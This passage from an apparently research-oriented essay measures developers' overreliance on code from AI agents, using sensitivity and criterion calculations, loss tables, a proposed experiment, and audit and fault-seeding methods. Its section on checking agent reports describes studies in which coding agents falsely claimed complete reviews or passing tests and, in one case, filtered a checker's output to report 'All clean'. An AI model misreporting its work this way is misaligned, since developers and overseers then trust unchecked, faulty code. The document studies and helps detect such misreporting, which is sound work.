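d′ = z(S) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(S) + z(F)]

For the agent's code, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.60) = 0.253, so d′ is 1.39 and c is −0.95. For copied code, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.30) = −0.524, so d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. The users tell sound code from faulty code about equally well from either source, but they are much more willing to accept the agent's. A course on spotting faults might help them with both sources, but it would not necessarily close the gap in acceptance.

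In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, so there was no evidence that they helped people tell the two apart.

The calculation fails when someone accepts all or none of the code, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds a half to the number of changes accepted and one to the total. A developer who accepts all eight sound changes then scores 8.5/9, or 94%. The formulas also assume that people's impressions of sound code vary as much as their impressions of faulty code. Researchers can check this by asking people how sure they are, not only whether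 they accept the code.

### When more willingness is justified

Whether the users are too willing to accept the agent's code depends on how often it is faulty and what each mistake costs. They should accept a piece of code if their impression of it is at least β times as likely to come from sound code as from faulty code, where

β = (share faulty ÷ share sound) × (loss from accepting faulty code ÷ loss from rejecting sound code).

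The best criterion is then ln(β)/d′. The last two columns show the total loss per 100 changes, assuming a loss of 1 for each sound change rejected and 10 for each faulty change accepted.

| Share of changes that are faulty | Best criterion | Loss if users accept 95% of sound and 60% of faulty | Loss if users accept 80% of sound and 30% of faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.15 | 16.9 | 25.6 |
| 5% | −0.47 | 34.8 | 34.0 |
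| 10% | 0.08 | 64.5 | 48.0 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 124.0 | 76.0 |

If 2% of the agent's changes and 10% of copied snippets are faulty, the users are right to accept the agent's code more readily, and should favour it even more than they do. If 10% of both are faulty, they should treat the two alike, and their leniency towards the agent makes their losses about a third higher than they should be.

The more lenient approach is better only when fewer than about 4.8% of changes are faulty. If accepting a fault does 100 times as much harm as rejecting sound code, as it might on a login page, the limit falls to 0.5%.

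### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether developers treat the two sources differently by showing them identical code, presented either as a forum snippet or as an agent's change. They could also vary whether the code already fits the project, which gives four groups.

| | Already fitted to the project | Still to be pasted and adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Forum snippet | The editor has inserted the answer and matched its names to the project's | The answer is on a forum page |
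| Agent's code | The change is in the project's files | The code is in a chat reply |

Each developer would be in one group and judge eight pieces of code, four of them with a deliberately added fault. Every piece would have a sound version and a faulty one, and each developer would be randomly shown one of the two. Some faults should show up in ordinary use, while others, like the hole in the balance lookup, should appear only with malicious input.

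The main outcomes would be the share of faulty code that developers accept and the share of sound code they reject, along with sensitivity and criterion. Before deciding whether to accept the code, developers would estimate the chance that it works and the chance that it is secure. The researchers would also record reading time and tests run, and ask anyone who rejected the code to name the fault, since people can reject faulty code for the wrong reason. *Offloading Score* (2026) suggests another outcome, how well people understand the code they submit, which a short quiz could measure.

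If developers accepted more faulty code from the agent than from forums even when both versions fitted equally well, the source would explain the difference. If they accepted fitted code more often from either source, the effort saved would be a better explanation.

The experiment would need several hundred developers. Suppose they accept 50% of faulty code from one source and 40% from the other. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 385 independent decisions on faulty code per source. Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some people accept more code than others. If each developer judges four faulty pieces of code, and decisions by the same developer correlate at 0.2, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6, to 616 decisions per source. That takes 154 developers per source, or 308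 in all.

A study would need about 1,250 developers to detect a 5-point difference, or to detect whether the effect of the source differs by 10 points between fitted and unfitted code. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 used lay people. Egli and Balebako describe recruiting developers as a significant bottleneck.

Several confounds would remain:

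- **Votes, summaries and tests.** Leaving out the forum's votes and comments and the agent's summary and test results isolates the effect of the source but makes the task less realistic. The researchers could run one version without them and another with them.
- **The tool that fits the snippet.** Developers may trust or distrust whatever inserted the forum code. The same simple renaming tool should therefore handle both sources, and the instructions should say so.
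- **Changes made while adapting.** People who paste code may add or remove faults. The researchers would have to examine the finished code as well as the decision to use it.
- **The share of faulty code.** Developers who realise that half of the code is faulty will probably become stricter than they are at work. In touch experiments described in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, people reported feeling a faint stimulus more often when the researchers had told them it was likely. The difference between sources could still be informative, but the acceptance rates themselves would not carry over to ordinary work.

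The experiment also couldn't show whether a gap in trust was warranted, because the researchers would have chosen the fault rate. To find out, they would have to test real forum answers and real agent-proposed changes for the same tasks.

### Checking what agents report

Researchers can test how honestly an agent reports its work by comparing its final message with its log, which doesn't require human reviewers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 12 models review sets of files with planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent viewed none of the distinctive lines in at least one file it was supposed to review. In 52.8% of these runs it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the omission.

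Claude Opus 5's reports on its incomplete runs always addressed how much it had read, but 59% falsely described the review as complete. Only 10% of Grok-4.6's reports on incomplete runs did so, but 66% did not mention that the review was incomplete. A benchmark that counted only false statements would have made Grok look far more honest than it was.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file. Some difference is inevitable, because an agent can't find a defect in a file it never opened. A comparison with agents that admitted skipping files would better show whether false claims are associated with worse reviews. Still, a user who believes the claim has no reason to check the unread files.

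Agents may less often falsely claim to have run tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the project's tests before their final message in all 288 steps. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), Parikh ran 14 combinations of model and software 18 times each and counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without having run any, failed to mention a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the others never did. But a combination with no such failures in 18 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 15%. The test costs about two dollars per combination, so researchers could easily run it more often.

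A test can also run without supporting the agent's claim. *AgentSWE* (2026) found six unsupported reports by agents that had built software. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In one case, the submitted file differed from every version the agent had tried. An auditor should therefore confirm that the tests ran on the version the agent submitted.

The auditor should also find out whether the tests could have failed. In mutation testing, someone deliberately breaks the code and checks that a test fails. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) describes an agent doing this to its own work. For the balance lookup, an auditor could start with a safe query and replace it with the unsafe one. The agent's two tests would pass with either query.

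Reports from real projects contain many errors too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 of them and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. In one session from the same collection, the agent filtered a code checker's output so that it showed only "Checked 236 files" and "No fixes applied". The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

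Even when few claims are wrong, many reports can contain an error. Leith checked the responses from one project that Claude had written entirely. About 94% of simple factual statements were accurate, but 22% to 23% of responses contained at least one error. If a report makes eight independent claims and each is 94% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is 39%. Judging by Yang and colleagues' published detection rates, about a fifth of the claims they could settle in their sample were unfaithful. They counted claims that went beyond the evidence as well as false ones, which may partly explain why their rate is higher than Leith's.

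A second AI can find many of these errors. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60% of them. When they gave it a list of common errors and had it compare each claim with the log, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team wrote the list and judged the claims, so a test against another team's judgements would be useful.

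Complaints from developers are a poorer measure. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time, although such episodes became less common overall. But the count omits every misleading report that a developer believed, which are the ones that matter for overreliance. Researchers could measure whether developers believe such reports by showing them the same change with an accurate or a misleading summary and comparing how often they approve it.

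### Auditing approved changes

A company can estimate overreliance in its own projects by having experienced reviewers recheck a random sample of its developers' decisions. If the developers approve 900 agent changes in a month and reject 100, for example, the reviewers would examine some from each group.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the month | 900 | 100 |
| Changes audited | 90 | 50 |
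| Faulty changes found | 6 | 20 |
| Estimated faulty changes | 60 | 40 |
| Estimated sound changes | 840 | 60 |

By this estimate, the developers accepted 60% of the faulty changes and 93% of the sound ones. Auditing only the approved changes would have shown how many faulty changes the developers accepted, but not how many they rejected.

The estimate is rough, because six faults in 90 changes are compatible with a range of about 28 to 124 faulty approvals. To narrow it, the company could combine several months, or audit more of the riskiest changes and adjust the totals for the uneven sampling. The auditors should not know who wrote a change or whether anyone approved it. They will miss some faults, so the true number is probably higher.

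A rise in approvals like the one Yu and colleagues found could come from better code or weaker checking. Repeated audits could settle which, because they would show whether developers were also approving a larger share of the faulty changes. To audit copied code the same way, the company would need developers' permission to record what they paste into their editors.

### Seeding faults in real work

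Random audits find few faults if most code is sound, so a company could insert a known fault into one in 50 agent changes and record whether the reviewer notices it. Measuring the catch rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 inserted faults, spread over 5,000 changes.

Reviewers should consent before anyone plants faults in the code they review. In 2021, Linux maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there sent deliberately faulty patches to test the review process without the maintainers' consent. A company can tell its reviewers that it will plant faults over the next six months without saying where. The warning may make them more careful, which could inflate the measured catch rate, but this effect may fade over the six months. The company should let reviewers decline, and it should not use the results to judge individuals, because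 reviewers may then reject sound code to protect themselves.

The faults must also never reach users. The company should seed them only in a separate copy of the project, with invented customer data and software that blocks the copy from release. It should reveal each fault as soon as the reviewer decides, then delete the faulty version so that no colleague or agent can reuse it. Some code is too dangerous to seed even with these precautions, such as code that could delete files or expose real passwords when run.

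A safer alternative is to have developers review old changes whose faults were discovered later. The faults are real, and nobody has to add one to current work. However, this tests developers only on known faults, so the company would still need seeded faults or thorough audits to learn about the kinds that usually stay hidden.
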